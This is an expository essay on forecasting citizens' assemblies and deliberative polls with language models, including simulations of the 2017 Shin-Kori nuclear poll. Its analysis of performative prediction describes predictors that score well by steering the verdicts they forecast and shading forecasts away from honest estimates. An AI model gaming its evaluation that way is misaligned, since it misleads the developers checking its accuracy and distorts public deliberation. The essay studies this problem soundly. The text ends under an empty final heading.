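# When forecasts of a citizens' assembly's verdict influence the assembly that is meant to check them

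## Deliberative assemblies, forecasts of their verdicts, and how influence distorts the check

A citizens' assembly is a group of citizens, picked by lottery, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. A deliberative poll surveys the same random sample twice, before and after its members read balanced material, question experts and talk in small groups. Governments and researchers use both to find out what the public would think about a question if it had the time and information to consider it. Some AI researchers propose to predict the outcome with a language model, use the prediction as a stand-in for the public's considered view, and occasionally convene real people to check it. This check depends on the assembly reaching its conclusion independently of the model. If the model's predictions or other text it generates reach the assembly's members, their conclusion may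 move towards the prediction, and the agreement between the two will then overstate the prediction's accuracy.

### How the two procedures work

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of the population on a set of policy questions, then invite the respondents to a meeting that usually lasts a weekend. Before the meeting, participants receive briefing material that people on opposing sides of the issue have normally reviewed for balance. At the meeting, they discuss the issue in small moderated groups, choose questions for a panel of experts, and hear the answers in a plenary session. Nobody presses them to agree, and at the end they fill in the first questionnaire again, individually and in private. The result is the second set of answers and the change from the first.

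A citizens' assembly takes more of its members' time, often several weekends over some months. Organisers typically write to thousands of randomly chosen households, then hold a second lottery among those who accept, weighted so that the final group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Members first learn from experts and interested parties, then weigh the options at facilitated tables, and finally draft recommendations and vote on them. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, gives supermajority agreement as the aim in its statement *AI governance*. Members therefore look for proposals that most of them can accept, whereas a deliberative poll only records opinions. In either case, the verdict is the body's conclusion, usually measured as the share of members who support an option at the end.

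The argument for treating the verdict of a hundred randomly chosen people as evidence about everybody else starts with sampling. A random sample resembles the population, so its opinions estimate the population's. But an ordinary poll asks many people about questions they have hardly considered, and, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* points out, it leaves no room for discussion and can be sensitive to the wording of the questions. If people who resemble the public get good conditions for thinking, their conclusion estimates what the public would endorse after the same effort. This claim is counterfactual because most of the public never deliberates, so nobody can observe what it would endorse if it did.

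Selection and deliberation can both fail. People who agree to spend weekends discussing pension policy differ from those who decline, and quotas on age or education don't fully correct for this. *Artificial Utopia* (2025), a study of how simulation might help democratic reform, lists bias and manipulation in the choice of members and topics among the known problems of assemblies, and notes that consensus may be unattainable or undesirable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* objects more broadly that deliberation by randomly selected groups captures only one aspect of democracy. Still, an assembly's verdict is the nearest thing to a measurement of considered opinion against which predictions can be tested.

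### Why predict a verdict

The main reason is cost. In *A proposal for importing society's values*, Jan Leike (2023) estimated that a reasonably representative assembly would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued that an AI system raises millions of small value-laden questions, such as what a chatbot should reply to someone who asks about abortion, which is too many to convene an assembly for each. Under his proposal, developers collect difficult value questions, pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them, and record the discussions. They then train a language model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's upbringing, politics and moral views. Finally, copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate on a new question, and a voting rule or a search for compromise turns their conclusions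 into an answer.

Leike presents this as a cheap approximation to real assemblies, not a replacement. He wants people involved in every important decision and real people to keep verifying some of the simulated results, in case the model generalises badly. Of the three ways he considers to measure the model's quality, comparison with a real assembly's decision comes closest to what matters but is the most expensive.

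*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the preferences that language models show when they choose between outcomes, retrained a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, which offered two outcomes, the study took six profiles from United States census data, added a party affiliation to each at random, and had a language model vote in the character of each. The six did not discuss anything. The training target was the share of votes for an outcome, so it could take only seven values. The retrained model, which was the smaller of the two, agreed with the simulated majority on 73.2% of test questions before training and 90.6% afterwards. Those figures measure how well one model learned to reproduce another model's role-play. They don't show how a human assembly would have voted, especially one whose members had talked to each other.

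Simulated deliberation is also attractive because it is fast. Oregon convened a citizens' assembly on recovery from COVID-19 in July and August 2020, which was quick for such an assembly, but the controversies it was to advise on were already well under way. Some scholars of deliberation therefore recommend simulation for time-sensitive consultation, as a complement to human deliberation. In one scenario, a public health official warned of a new virus has a language model write out a deliberation among varied personas within minutes, edits a five-page summary, and sends it to affected communities for comment within 72 hours. The summary gives people something concrete to respond to, but because the simulated conclusion is the first thing they read about the issue, their comments can't serve as an independent test of it.

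A fourth proposal keeps real individuals but lets them stay away from the discussion. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI agent. The agent interviews the user, keeps a written memory of the user's views, and joins deliberations on the user's behalf, often without the user's knowledge. It writes an opinion, may draft a candidate statement for the group, and ranks the candidates. A voting rule then uses all the rankings to pick the consensus statement. Each opinion is in effect a prediction of what an absent person would say, and there is some reason to doubt these predictions. When agents wrote from memory alone, their opinions resembled one another more than when the agents had first interviewed their users on the topic (average similarity 0.745 against 0.649), and in one deliberation 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase.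 Low and colleagues take this as a hint that the language model's own leanings affect the opinions, though only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews.

*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues for keeping language models well away from formal democratic decision-making, but welcomes them in the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information and hold leaders to account. On this view, accuracy would not make a predictor more acceptable in public decisions. The proposals above, however, depend on accurate predictions, so they need a way to establish that accuracy.

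### The loop, and the routes into it

Put together, prediction and checking form a loop of five steps:

1. Predict. The predictor, an AI system, gives a forecast: a stated estimate of the verdict.
2. Expose. Something that the predictor produced reaches the people who will deliberate.
3. Convene. The assembly meets and reaches its verdict.
4. Compare. The developers measure the distance between forecast and verdict.
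5. Retrain. They use the verdict as new training data, and the next forecast comes from the updated predictor.

The second step can happen without anyone planning it, and Leike's proposal includes it for convenience. He wants AI to do as much of the intellectual labour as possible while humans supply the values, so an AI system researches each question and writes a neutral overview, an assistant answers the participants' questions, and another system acts as an impartial facilitator. The people whose recorded deliberations train the model, and whose later verdicts might test it, would therefore do much of their thinking with AI help. He also suggests repeating the data collection and training as moral views change, so the model could influence the deliberations used to retrain it. Leike saw part of the difficulty. He asks how someone who knows nothing about a topic could get help with it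 without being steered in a way that affects the final decision.

Assembly members can be influenced in several ways. The most direct is a published forecast, from which members learn what people like them are expected to conclude. A briefing text can influence them through its choice of arguments. If it gives four arguments for a policy and two against, readers may infer that the case for the policy is stronger, whether or not the writer intended this. A chatbot can give each member a different answer in private, where the other members cannot correct it. A mediator drafts statements for the group to accept or amend, and so decides which compromises the group considers. A facilitator chooses who speaks next, which remarks to summarise and when to move on.

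Only the published forecast contains the predicted number. The other routes can still move the verdict towards that number if they involve the model that made the forecast, or one with similar training data. If a model forecasts support for a carbon tax because the arguments in its training data favour one, a briefing it writes will probably favour one too.

Live events already use such routes. In a talk archived on the transcript site SayIt, a speaker describes a one-day event in which 45 online rooms talked for about an hour, after which language models began to combine the participants' ideas. Experts then answered questions about the feasibility of the resulting proposals, people voted, and more than 85% agreed that the proposals were very good ideas. The speaker mentions no forecast that the vote could have checked. But people voted after seeing the models' output, so the 85% figure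 does not measure how much of the agreement came from the participants' ideas and how much from the way the models combined them.

### A linear model of influence

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, wrote down a simple model of predictions that change what they predict. Chan's subject was the probability of a yes-or-no event, but the same formula carries over to the share of an assembly that supports an option:

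observed verdict = α × forecast + (1 − α) × unexposed verdict

The unexposed verdict is the verdict the assembly would have reached if it had not been exposed to anything from the predictor. The influence coefficient α measures how far exposure moves the verdict toward the forecast, as a fraction of the gap between the unexposed verdict and the forecast. At α = 0 the predictor has no influence, and at α = 1 the assembly reaches whatever verdict was forecast.

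Two different errors now need separate names. Measured error is the distance from the forecast to the verdict that the assembly actually reached. True error is the distance from the forecast to the unexposed verdict. Subtracting the forecast from both sides of the formula gives the relation between them:

measured error = (1 − α) × true error

Suppose that 62% of an assembly would have supported a proposal without exposure to the forecast, that the forecast was 50%, and that α is 0.5. The observed verdict is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 62, or 56%, so the forecast appears to be wrong by 6 points when it was wrong by 12. If a recommendation requires 60% support, the exposure also causes a proposal that would have passed to fail.

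The developers in this example see only two numbers, a forecast of 50% and a verdict of 56%. These fit very different situations, depending on an α that they have not measured:

| Influence coefficient α | Unexposed verdict | True error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 6 points |
| 0.25 | 58% | 8 points |
| 0.5 | 62% | 12 points |
| 0.75 | 74% | 24 points |

To tell these rows apart, the developers need to estimate what the verdict would have been without exposure to the predictor, because comparing the forecast with the actual verdict more carefully won't show this. They could use a second assembly that had no contact with the predictor, for example, but they would need several such assemblies or large ones, since chance alone moves the result of a random sample of 100 people by about 5 percentage points in either direction. Comparing the forecast with a deliberation that ended before the predictor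 existed, such as South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors, avoids the problem of influence altogether.

A self-confirming forecast matches the verdict observed after the forecast has influenced the assembly. In the linear model with α below 1, only a correct forecast matches exactly, because influence shrinks the observed error without eliminating it. Partial influence therefore does the most harm to checks that accept near misses. At α = 0.8, developers who approve any predictor that comes within 5 points of the observed verdict will approve forecasts that are wrong by up to 25 points. At α = 1, every forecast matches the observed verdict, so the check has no value.

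Retraining also raises the question of which forecasts the scoring rewards. Chan examined forecasters rewarded by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which reporting one's honest probability gives the best expected score, provided that the report doesn't affect the event. Chan proved that once the report does affect the event, honesty is no longer the best strategy under any such rule, except in special cases such as an event with a probability of exactly one half. The distortion can be large. Suppose the assembly has a 62% probability of endorsing a proposal before the forecast has any influence, and α = 0.5. Under the common quadratic rule, with no penalty for misreporting, the best-scoring forecast is 100%, which raises the actual probability of endorsement to 81%.

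Forecasts of vote shares are less open to this distortion. Their measured error is still smallest when the forecast equals the unexposed verdict, so shading the forecast doesn't reduce it. A larger α does. If two predictors are equally inaccurate, developers who look only at measured error will keep the one whose briefings are more persuasive.

The linear model is a simplification, and its weakest part is probably the use of a single α for a whole assembly. Members who know the subject well or distrust the source should be influenced less than others. Forecasts can also make the predicted outcome less likely, as when supporters of a candidate whose victory looks certain stay at home. In Chan's second model, which covers such reactions, a perfectly accurate forecast of 90% changes the true probability to about 64%, which makes the forecast look inaccurate. An assembly whose members resented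 a published prediction might behave like this, and the measured error would then overstate the true error.

The unexposed verdict is the standard only for testing whether the predictor correctly forecast what people would have concluded without its help. The model does not imply that this verdict is better. An assembly with a clear and accurate AI-written briefing may well reach a wiser conclusion than the same assembly without it.

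### Influence, circular validation and drift

A predictor can influence an assembly's verdict without making the check circular, and the check can be circular without the outputs drifting. People who worry about AI in deliberation often conflate these three claims.

A predictor influences an assembly when something it produced makes the verdict differ from the one the assembly would have reached without it. The influence need not be intended, and it need not bring the verdict closer to the forecast. If the forecast is 50% support and an AI-written briefing raises actual support from 62% to 66%, the briefing has influenced the assembly, but the measured error has grown from 12 points to 16. Detecting influence requires comparing exposed and unexposed groups, or at least a record of why people changed their minds, and such records are hard to get. On Habermolt, 8 of the 91 users whose site-hosted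 agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. Low and colleagues note that the platform cannot distinguish revisions that correct an agent's misstatement from those that reflect a change in the user's view, perhaps from reading the consensus statement. The other 83 users did not necessarily agree with the opinions submitted for them, since some may never have looked at them.

Circular validation is the reasoning error of counting agreement between a forecast and a verdict as a sign of accuracy when the predictor helped to produce that agreement. In the example above, developers who announce that their forecast came within 6 points make this error even if they never run another round. If they had scored the same forecast against a separate, unexposed assembly, the check would not have been circular, although the influence on the first assembly would have been just as strong.

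Drift occurs when forecasts and verdicts move together, over several rounds, away from what unexposed assemblies would conclude. A circular check does not have to lead to drift. Suppose the developers retrain on the 56% and forecast 56% next time, but the next assembly would still reach 62% by itself. The second forecast is then closer to the truth than the first. Drift sets in only if something carries the influence forward, for instance if earlier forecasts have changed the opinions that new members bring. Drift is also the hardest of the three claims to establish, because forecasts and verdicts that move together over the years may simply reflect a change in public opinion, which Leike wants a retrained system to follow.

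## Testing simulated deliberation against the 2017 Shin-Kori nuclear poll

In autumn 2017, 471 South Koreans spent a month considering whether their country should finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and a majority said yes. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had six language models simulate the poll. The simulations came after the verdict and could not have influenced it, so α was certainly 0. All six ended with a majority for abandoning the reactors.

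### The poll

Moon Jae-in became president in 2017 promising to end South Korea's use of nuclear power, and his government suspended work on the two reactors. They were 28.8% complete and had already cost about $1.4 billion, and the suspension drew protests. The government then appointed a commission to hold a deliberative poll on whether to finish them. According to Participedia, an online archive of public participation, the commission surveyed 20,000 people, found 5,981 willing to take part, and drew 500 of them at random, balancing the sample by sex, age and opinion on the reactors.

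Participants received a 70-page sourcebook in which each side wrote a chapter, and half the copies had the chapters in reverse order. They could also watch eleven video lectures and put questions to experts from both camps. The 471 who stayed to the end then met for three days of presentations, question sessions and hour-long discussions in groups of nine or ten. Many complained afterwards that an hour was too short for so many people, especially as each group spent much of it writing questions for the experts.

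Power Magazine reported that the commission surveyed the panel four times, and Jang and colleagues use three of these surveys. Among members who chose a side, 57.0% favoured resuming construction before they received any information, 59.3% after presentations and study material, and 59.2% after the three-day meeting. Jung's *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project* (2017) reported the official result on the day. That result is slightly different because it divides the whole panel between the two sides, while the 59.2% leaves out members who were still undecided.

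These percentages understate how much the panel moved, because the share of undecided members fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. As a share of all members, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. The undecided members who made up their minds divided in roughly the same proportions as those who had started with an opinion.

Nobody could have predicted this outcome from the topic alone. Matsui (2020) compares the poll with the Japanese government's 2012 poll on nuclear power, after which support for abolishing nuclear power had risen significantly. The Korean panel partly shared that view. Most of its members wanted to finish these two reactors, but 53.2% wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in the long run. Moon accepted the recommendation and construction resumed.

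Some commentators had objected that by stopping construction before the poll, the government pressured the panel to vote against the reactors. The government may therefore have influenced the verdict, even though no predictor did.

### The simulation

The commission released the individual answers to its first survey without names. From these records, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents for each of the six models. Each agent is a language model instructed to answer as one respondent, described by age, sex, province, occupation and party. The researchers chose respondents who matched the panel in sex, age and initial opinion, but they didn't tell the agents that opinion, so the model had to infer it from the five attributes.

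Each agent first answered a private survey on whether it would resume or halt construction. It then read two short summaries, one for each side, and answered again. Next, the agents debated in 83 groups of six for three rounds. In each round, every agent read the whole discussion so far and spoke once. The researchers repeated the survey after every round.

Two variants of the experiment used the same agents. In the sealed monologue, each agent saw only its own earlier contributions, so the rest of the group could not have caused any change in its position. In the restated-position condition, the researchers reminded each agent in the first round which side its real respondent had taken in 2017, unless that respondent had been undecided.

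The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

| | First survey | After information | After deliberation | After monologue | After debate with restated positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
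| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

Before deliberation began, the models' support for the reactors ranged from 29% to 89%, and only Claude-Haiku-5.5 was close enough to the real panel for chance to explain the difference. The two summaries then lowered support in five of the six models, by almost 17 points in Claude-Haiku-5.5, whereas the real panel's support rose slightly after the information stage.

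After the debate, the closest model was still 10 points below the panel and the furthest almost 29. A forecast that the first survey's percentage would not change would have missed by 2.2 points. Even a guess of 50% would have come closer than any of the six debates.

When support for nuclear power differed by more than 5 points between two groups of real respondents in the first survey, the agents put the groups in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, depending on the model. They were much worse at estimating what share of a group held an opinion, with an average error of 10 to 32 points. On eight other policy questions from Korean national surveys, the models didn't get the order right in a majority of comparisons. This may be because the agents in that part of the study had no party affiliation.

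### Why the debates made so little difference

If agents learn from each other, a debate should produce a different result from a set of monologues. In the Shin-Kori simulations, the two results differed by at most 9 points, and neither matched the panel's final share in any model. Jang and colleagues had found a similar result in debates on the national survey questions. Agents often changed sides in those debates, but five of the six models produced nearly the same average result when the agents could not see each other's contributions.

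A further experiment suggests a reason. The researchers gave each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the argument's stated source. Among GPT-6-sol agents, 74.5% switched sides when no source was given, 33.5% when the argument was attributed to an expert, 18.1% when it was attributed to another participant, and 92.6% when it was presented as the agent's own earlier contribution. The percentages differed in the other models, but in every model fewer agents switched when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no source.

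None of this is obvious from reading the debates. The agents answered each other's points, spoke respectfully and gave reasons for both sides. Two other language models graded debates on the survey questions for such qualities, and groups in which nobody changed position scored at least as well on almost every measure as groups with more opinion change. Developers who read transcripts to judge whether a simulated assembly is realistic would therefore learn little about whether its verdict can be trusted.

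Reminding the agents of the respondents' real positions brought all six models closer to the panel, but mostly because the agents adopted the positions they were given. When the reminder contradicted the answer an agent had given after the summaries, the agent's final answer matched the reminder in 88% to 100% of cases. Copying the real answers from the first survey would have worked better than simulating a debate about them.

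### Limits of the test

The simulated discussion had no expert presentations, question sessions or moderators, and it replaced the real panel's sourcebook and lectures with a few hundred characters of text for each side. A fuller simulation might do better, but the missing material can't explain the errors in the first survey, when the real panel had not received any information either.

Five attributes also give a model very little information about a person. Two engineers of the same age, from the same province and with the same party, can easily disagree about a reactor. Leike's simulated assemblies would have richer profiles and training on real deliberations, so this test is better evidence about prompting ordinary chatbots with census-style profiles than about his proposal. Jang and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the test doesn't show whether longer reasoning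 would have helped.

The commission didn't release individual answers from the later surveys, so the researchers could compare only totals. They can't say whether the agents that changed sides resembled the people who did. The comparison also rests on one poll. The six models all erred in the same direction on one question, but they may have the same bias against nuclear power from similar training data, in which case their errors aren't independent.

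### A predictor that already knows the verdict

Models tested on an old poll cannot influence its verdict, but they may have learned it during training, because the Shin-Kori result has been available in newspapers and on websites since 2017. When Jang and colleagues asked the models directly, without assigning them a persona, all six correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction.

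Contamination by prior knowledge reduces the measured error by moving the forecast towards the verdict. Exposure also reduces it, but by moving the verdict towards the forecast. If the simulations had ended near 59%, the models might only have been reproducing the reported result. For the same reason, asking a model what share of the panel voted to resume would not test its ability to forecast this poll.

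To see whether memory of the real case had affected the agents, the researchers repeated the experiment with a fictional plant. They renamed the reactors Garam 1 and 2, removed the date, and replaced the names of nearby towns with phrases such as "a village near the site", but kept the arguments and figures. No model came more than 2 points closer to the real panel, and three moved further away: GPT-6-sol fell from 44.2% to 37.3%, Claude-Haiku-5.5 from 36.9% to 20.3%, and GPT-6-luna from 45.0% to 18.7%.

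Jang and colleagues conclude that knowing the outcome doesn't explain the mismatch. That seems right, since knowing the outcome should bring a model's answer closer to the panel's. But the real names may have helped the three models that moved away from the panel when the names were fictional. GPT-6-luna was 14.2 points from the panel with the real names and 40.5 points away with the fictional ones. If memory caused the whole difference, it had closed about 65% of the gap, and the original test made the model look much better than it was.

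The experiment can't establish this, because a real power station's name has associations other than the poll result. The disguise was also incomplete. The summaries still mentioned an earthquake in Gyeongju and a project that was 28.8% complete, so a model could have recognised the case. The simulations failed even with the answer available, so these doubts mainly concern how large the failure was. They would matter much more if the simulations had succeeded. A sealed forecast of an assembly that has not yet met would prevent the verdict from influencing the forecast and the forecast from influencing the assembly.

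### Have other predictors done better?

A second test on an old deliberative poll had similar results. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) used America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters discussed five policy areas. They built an agent for each participant from 13 attributes and surveyed the agents before and after they read balanced briefing material. The agents differed most clearly from the participants on five questions about supporters of the opposing party. On a scale from 0 to 10, the real participants became less hostile by 0.21 points. Agents using GPT-5.1 became more hostile by 0.50 points, while hostility fell five to seven times as much as it had among the participants for agents using three other models and hardly changed for those using DeepSeek V3.

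GPT-5.1 did better on policy, the usual subject of an assembly, but it still moved in the opposite direction from the participants on 12 of 47 questions. The comparison puts the models at some disadvantage, since most of the agents only read a text, while the people also talked to each other and questioned experts. Letting agents see other agents' responses made GPT-5.1 reverse direction less often, but it made Gemini 2.0 Flash exaggerate the change much more than it already had.

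Even people's reactions to a few messages are hard to imitate. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports an experiment in which 391 people each read three peer messages on a topic such as universal basic income, and an agent modelled on each person received the same messages. The participants' opinions changed little overall, shifting slightly towards more balanced positions, and the agents did not reproduce the participants' updates well.

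Training on records of real discussions makes simulated deliberation more realistic. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 697 groups of four people discussing a controversial statement through posts and paired chats. Participants reported their private opinions before and after. Untrained agents converged on a common opinion much more than the people did. Training three small models on part of the data brought the agents' convergence closer to that of real groups, including groups and topics absent from the training data. The models still made errors in simulating how individual opinions changed.

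The best result so far comes from a Google DeepMind study, *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025). Its data came from British groups of three to five people. Each member wrote an opinion on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, the members criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. Jarrett and colleagues trained models to write a person's criticism from that person's opinion and the draft, then tested them on people and questions absent from the training data. Even when the models wrote every member's criticism, the revised statement was about as acceptable to the group as the original revision. Criticisms from models without this training led to clearly worse statements.

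The models succeeded, but at an easier task than forecasting an assembly. They already had each person's written opinion on the question, and the members never saw what the others had written, so there was no discussion to simulate. Another language model estimated how acceptable the statements were, and Jarrett and colleagues say that people still need to confirm those estimates. The human criticisms used as the standard were also responses to an AI-written draft. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can take people's place in a process that AI already influences, and doesn't show what those people would have concluded without AI.

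Language models can also predict, with some success, opinions that people form without deliberating. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained models on choices that Brazilian volunteers had made between pairs of policy proposals in 2022. The models predicted the volunteers' other choices better than a rule that assumed everyone agrees with their own side's candidate on every proposal. Adding these predictions to a sample of real answers also gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone.

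The accuracy of a prediction also depends on how the model is asked for it. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) had GPT-4o-mini predict answers to 84 questions from a large American survey, either by answering as one individual after another or by estimating the whole distribution of answers at once. Estimating the distribution was more accurate in 77% of cases, partly because the simulated individuals were too much alike. A predictor of assemblies might likewise do better to estimate the vote directly than to simulate a debate. But the survey data was public before the model's training cutoff, so Gong and colleagues could not rule out that the model had seen some of the results.

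### How much influence would have reversed the majority

The simulations came nine years too late to affect the Shin-Kori panel. Suppose, though, that someone had shown its members one of these results as a forecast before they voted. In the linear model, the forecast creates a majority for halting construction if

α > (unexposed verdict − 50) / (unexposed verdict − forecast)

The panel's 59.2% serves as the verdict reached without seeing a forecast, and it is 9.2 points above an even split. GPT-6-sol's forecast of 44.2% is 15.0 points below that verdict, so showing it to the panel would have had to close about 0.61 of the gap (9.2 / 15.0) to reach an even split. That is a large effect to expect from a single number shown to people who had studied the issue for a month. For DeepSeek-V4.1's forecast of 30.6%, the threshold is about 0.32 (9.2 / 28.6). In either case, about 42 of the roughly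 455 members who took a side would have had to switch.

Oddly, the less accurate forecast needs less influence to reverse the result. This follows from the assumption that α stays the same however far the forecast is from members' views. But members might well dismiss a prediction of 31% when most people at their table want to finish the reactors.

If the panel had seen GPT-6-sol's forecast and α had been 0.65, the observed verdict would have been 49.5% in favour of the reactors, and the panel would have recommended abandoning them. The developers would have seen that the forecast picked the winning side and missed the vote by about 5 points, but it was 15 points off what the panel would have decided without seeing it.

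## Published election forecasts and voters who react to them

Nobody showed the Shin-Kori panel a forecast, so nobody knows how large α would have been. The best evidence comes from elections, where voters have long been able to read forecasts of the result before they vote. Some voters may move towards the leading side (a bandwagon effect) and others towards the trailing side (an underdog effect).

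### How a published forecast can come true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that these reactions made economic forecasting impossible, because a forecast with enough authority would change the activity it was meant to predict. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied, in a paper on prices, that a public prediction can allow for its own effect and still come true. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about elections that year. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, set out Simon's argument, which runs as follows for a candidate's share of the vote:

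1. If the published forecast is 0%, the actual vote must be equal to the forecast or above it, since no vote share is below zero.
2. If the forecast is 100%, the actual vote must be equal to the forecast or below it.
3. Assume that the vote depends continuously on the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the vote jump.
4. As the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the vote starts at or above it and ends at or below it. Without a jump, the two must be equal somewhere on the way.

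The last step applies the intermediate value theorem from calculus. It proves that at least one self-confirming forecast exists, and there may be several. It doesn't prove that such a forecast equals the vote people would have cast without reading it.

Suppose that 60% of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a forecast, and that voters react to how far ahead the candidate seems to be:

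observed vote = unexposed vote + b × (forecast − 50)

A positive b describes a bandwagon effect and a negative b an underdog effect.

| Reaction | Vote after a published forecast of 60% | Self-confirming forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon, b = 0.2 | 62% | 62.5% |
| None, b = 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Underdog, b = −0.25 | 57.5% | 58% |

In the bandwagon case, a forecaster who correctly predicts the unexposed vote appears to be wrong by 2 points, while one who publishes 62.5% appears to be exactly right despite overstating the candidate's unexposed support by 2.5 points. In the linear model with α below 1, where people move towards the forecast itself, a forecast that is wrong about the unexposed vote can't match the result exactly. If people respond to which side is winning, even an exact match between forecast and verdict may result from the forecast's influence.

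### Calibration after publication

Simon's argument applies to a forecast of a single number and requires voters' reaction to it to be continuous. Perdomo dropped the continuity requirement in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) and showed how to find forecasts that pass much stricter tests.

A forecaster is calibrated if events that receive a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Stricter tests demand the same within groups of cases, for instance among assemblies on housing. Perdomo writes each test as a function c(x, p), where x stands for the known features of a case and p for the forecast. With y as the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the forecaster passes if the average of

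c(x, p) × (y − p)

is close to zero. If c equals 1 in every case, the test only compares the average forecast with the average outcome. If c equals 1 for housing assemblies with forecasts near 70% and 0 for all other cases, the test checks those assemblies alone.

Perdomo proved that a forecaster can efficiently learn to pass broad collections of such tests, however people react to the forecasts. The forecaster publishes a series of predictions and observes what happens after each. One suitable algorithm gives more weight to earlier errors from similar cases and similar forecasts, then looks for a new forecast at which the weighted errors cancel out. After many rounds, the final predictor picks one of the earlier prediction rules at random for each forecast. Quadrupling the number of observations roughly halves the remaining miscalibration.

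Perdomo uses a single yes-or-no event to show that forecasts can be calibrated in this sense and still predict very poorly. The event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the published probability p is one half or less, and with probability p − 0.01 if p is above one half. Every fixed forecast is therefore wrong by one percentage point. Simon's argument doesn't apply because the event's probability jumps when p crosses one half.

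The forecaster could toss a coin to decide whether to publish 0.500 or 0.502. The event then has a probability of 0.510 if the forecast is 0.500 and 0.492 if it is 0.502, so the forecast and the probability both average 0.501. A test could reveal the two errors only by treating 0.500 and 0.502 differently. As the forecaster brings the two numbers closer together, the forecasts come to satisfy every bounded test that varies continuously with the forecast p.

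These forecasts are always about one half, so they are useless for telling which events will happen. They explain none of the variance in the outcomes, and their average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecaster gets the lowest error, 0.01, by practically deciding the outcome. Publishing 0 makes the event almost impossible, and publishing 1 makes it almost certain.

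If the event is an assembly's endorsement of a proposal, developers could find their forecasts well calibrated even though those forecasts determined almost every verdict. Perdomo notes that someone who saw only the data might mistake such a predictor for an excellent one with no influence. Good calibration after publication therefore doesn't show that α is small. Choosing the predictor with the lowest squared error would be worse in this example, because it favours the one that determines verdicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of reducing error: learning, which fits predictions to people's current behaviour, and steering, which changes behaviour to make it easier to predict.

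No real assembly is likely to follow a forecast this closely, but even ordinary calibration is hard to establish when verdicts are rare. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) quotes Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood, who argue that there have been too few presidential elections to evaluate forecasts of them empirically. Forecasts of assemblies that meet only occasionally would have the same problem. If developers gave 20 proposals an 80% chance of endorsement, they should expect 16 endorsements, but 14 or 18 would not be surprising.

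### Polls that change opinions about policies

The election-related experiment closest to an assembly's task dealt with policies instead of candidates. Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, surveyed 234 Americans online about reducing troop levels in Afghanistan, signing more free trade agreements and financing elections with public money. Respondents stated the probability, from 0 to 100, that they would vote for each proposal in a referendum. After some unrelated questions, they read a figure for the share of Americans who supported each proposal, then answered the original questions again. The researchers described these figures as averages of the best available polls but had drawn them at random between 20% and 80%. They told respondents the true figures at the end.

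Respondents' own support was 8.1 points higher on average when the stated share was 80% than when it was 20%. The two shares are 60 points apart, so this corresponds to an α of about 0.14 (8.1 / 60) in the linear model.

The effect was largest for free trade, at 13.5 points. The smaller estimates for Afghanistan (6.3 points) and public financing (3.5 points) could be due to chance. Rothschild and Malhotra suggest that free trade was different because it divided both parties internally, and because more respondents were undecided about it and unsure what others thought.

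People with firm opinions moved least. In the statistical model, the change from 20% to 80% raised support by 18.8 points in someone who started at exactly 50, an α of about 0.31. The predicted effect falls steadily with distance from 50 and is close to zero for someone who started at 0 or 100.

These figures measure an immediate reaction to a single number. Rothschild and Malhotra didn't test whether the effect lasted. They also had no group that answered the second time without seeing a poll, because they wanted to compare different levels of public support with each other. This design makes it hard to tell whether respondents moved towards the number they read, as in the linear model, or towards whichever side had a majority.

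A second experiment found less influence. LSE EUROPP, a politics blog at the London School of Economics, reports that respondents who saw polls on issues such as refugees and vaccination held much the same opinions as respondents who didn't. Those who changed their estimate of what others thought after seeing the vaccination poll also tended to move towards the majority opinion. This is weaker evidence of a bandwagon effect, because they weren't chosen at random and may have differed from the rest. Still, the two experiments are compatible if polls mainly affect people who find them surprising. Random figures between 20% and 80% would often surprise people.

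### Win probabilities and turnout

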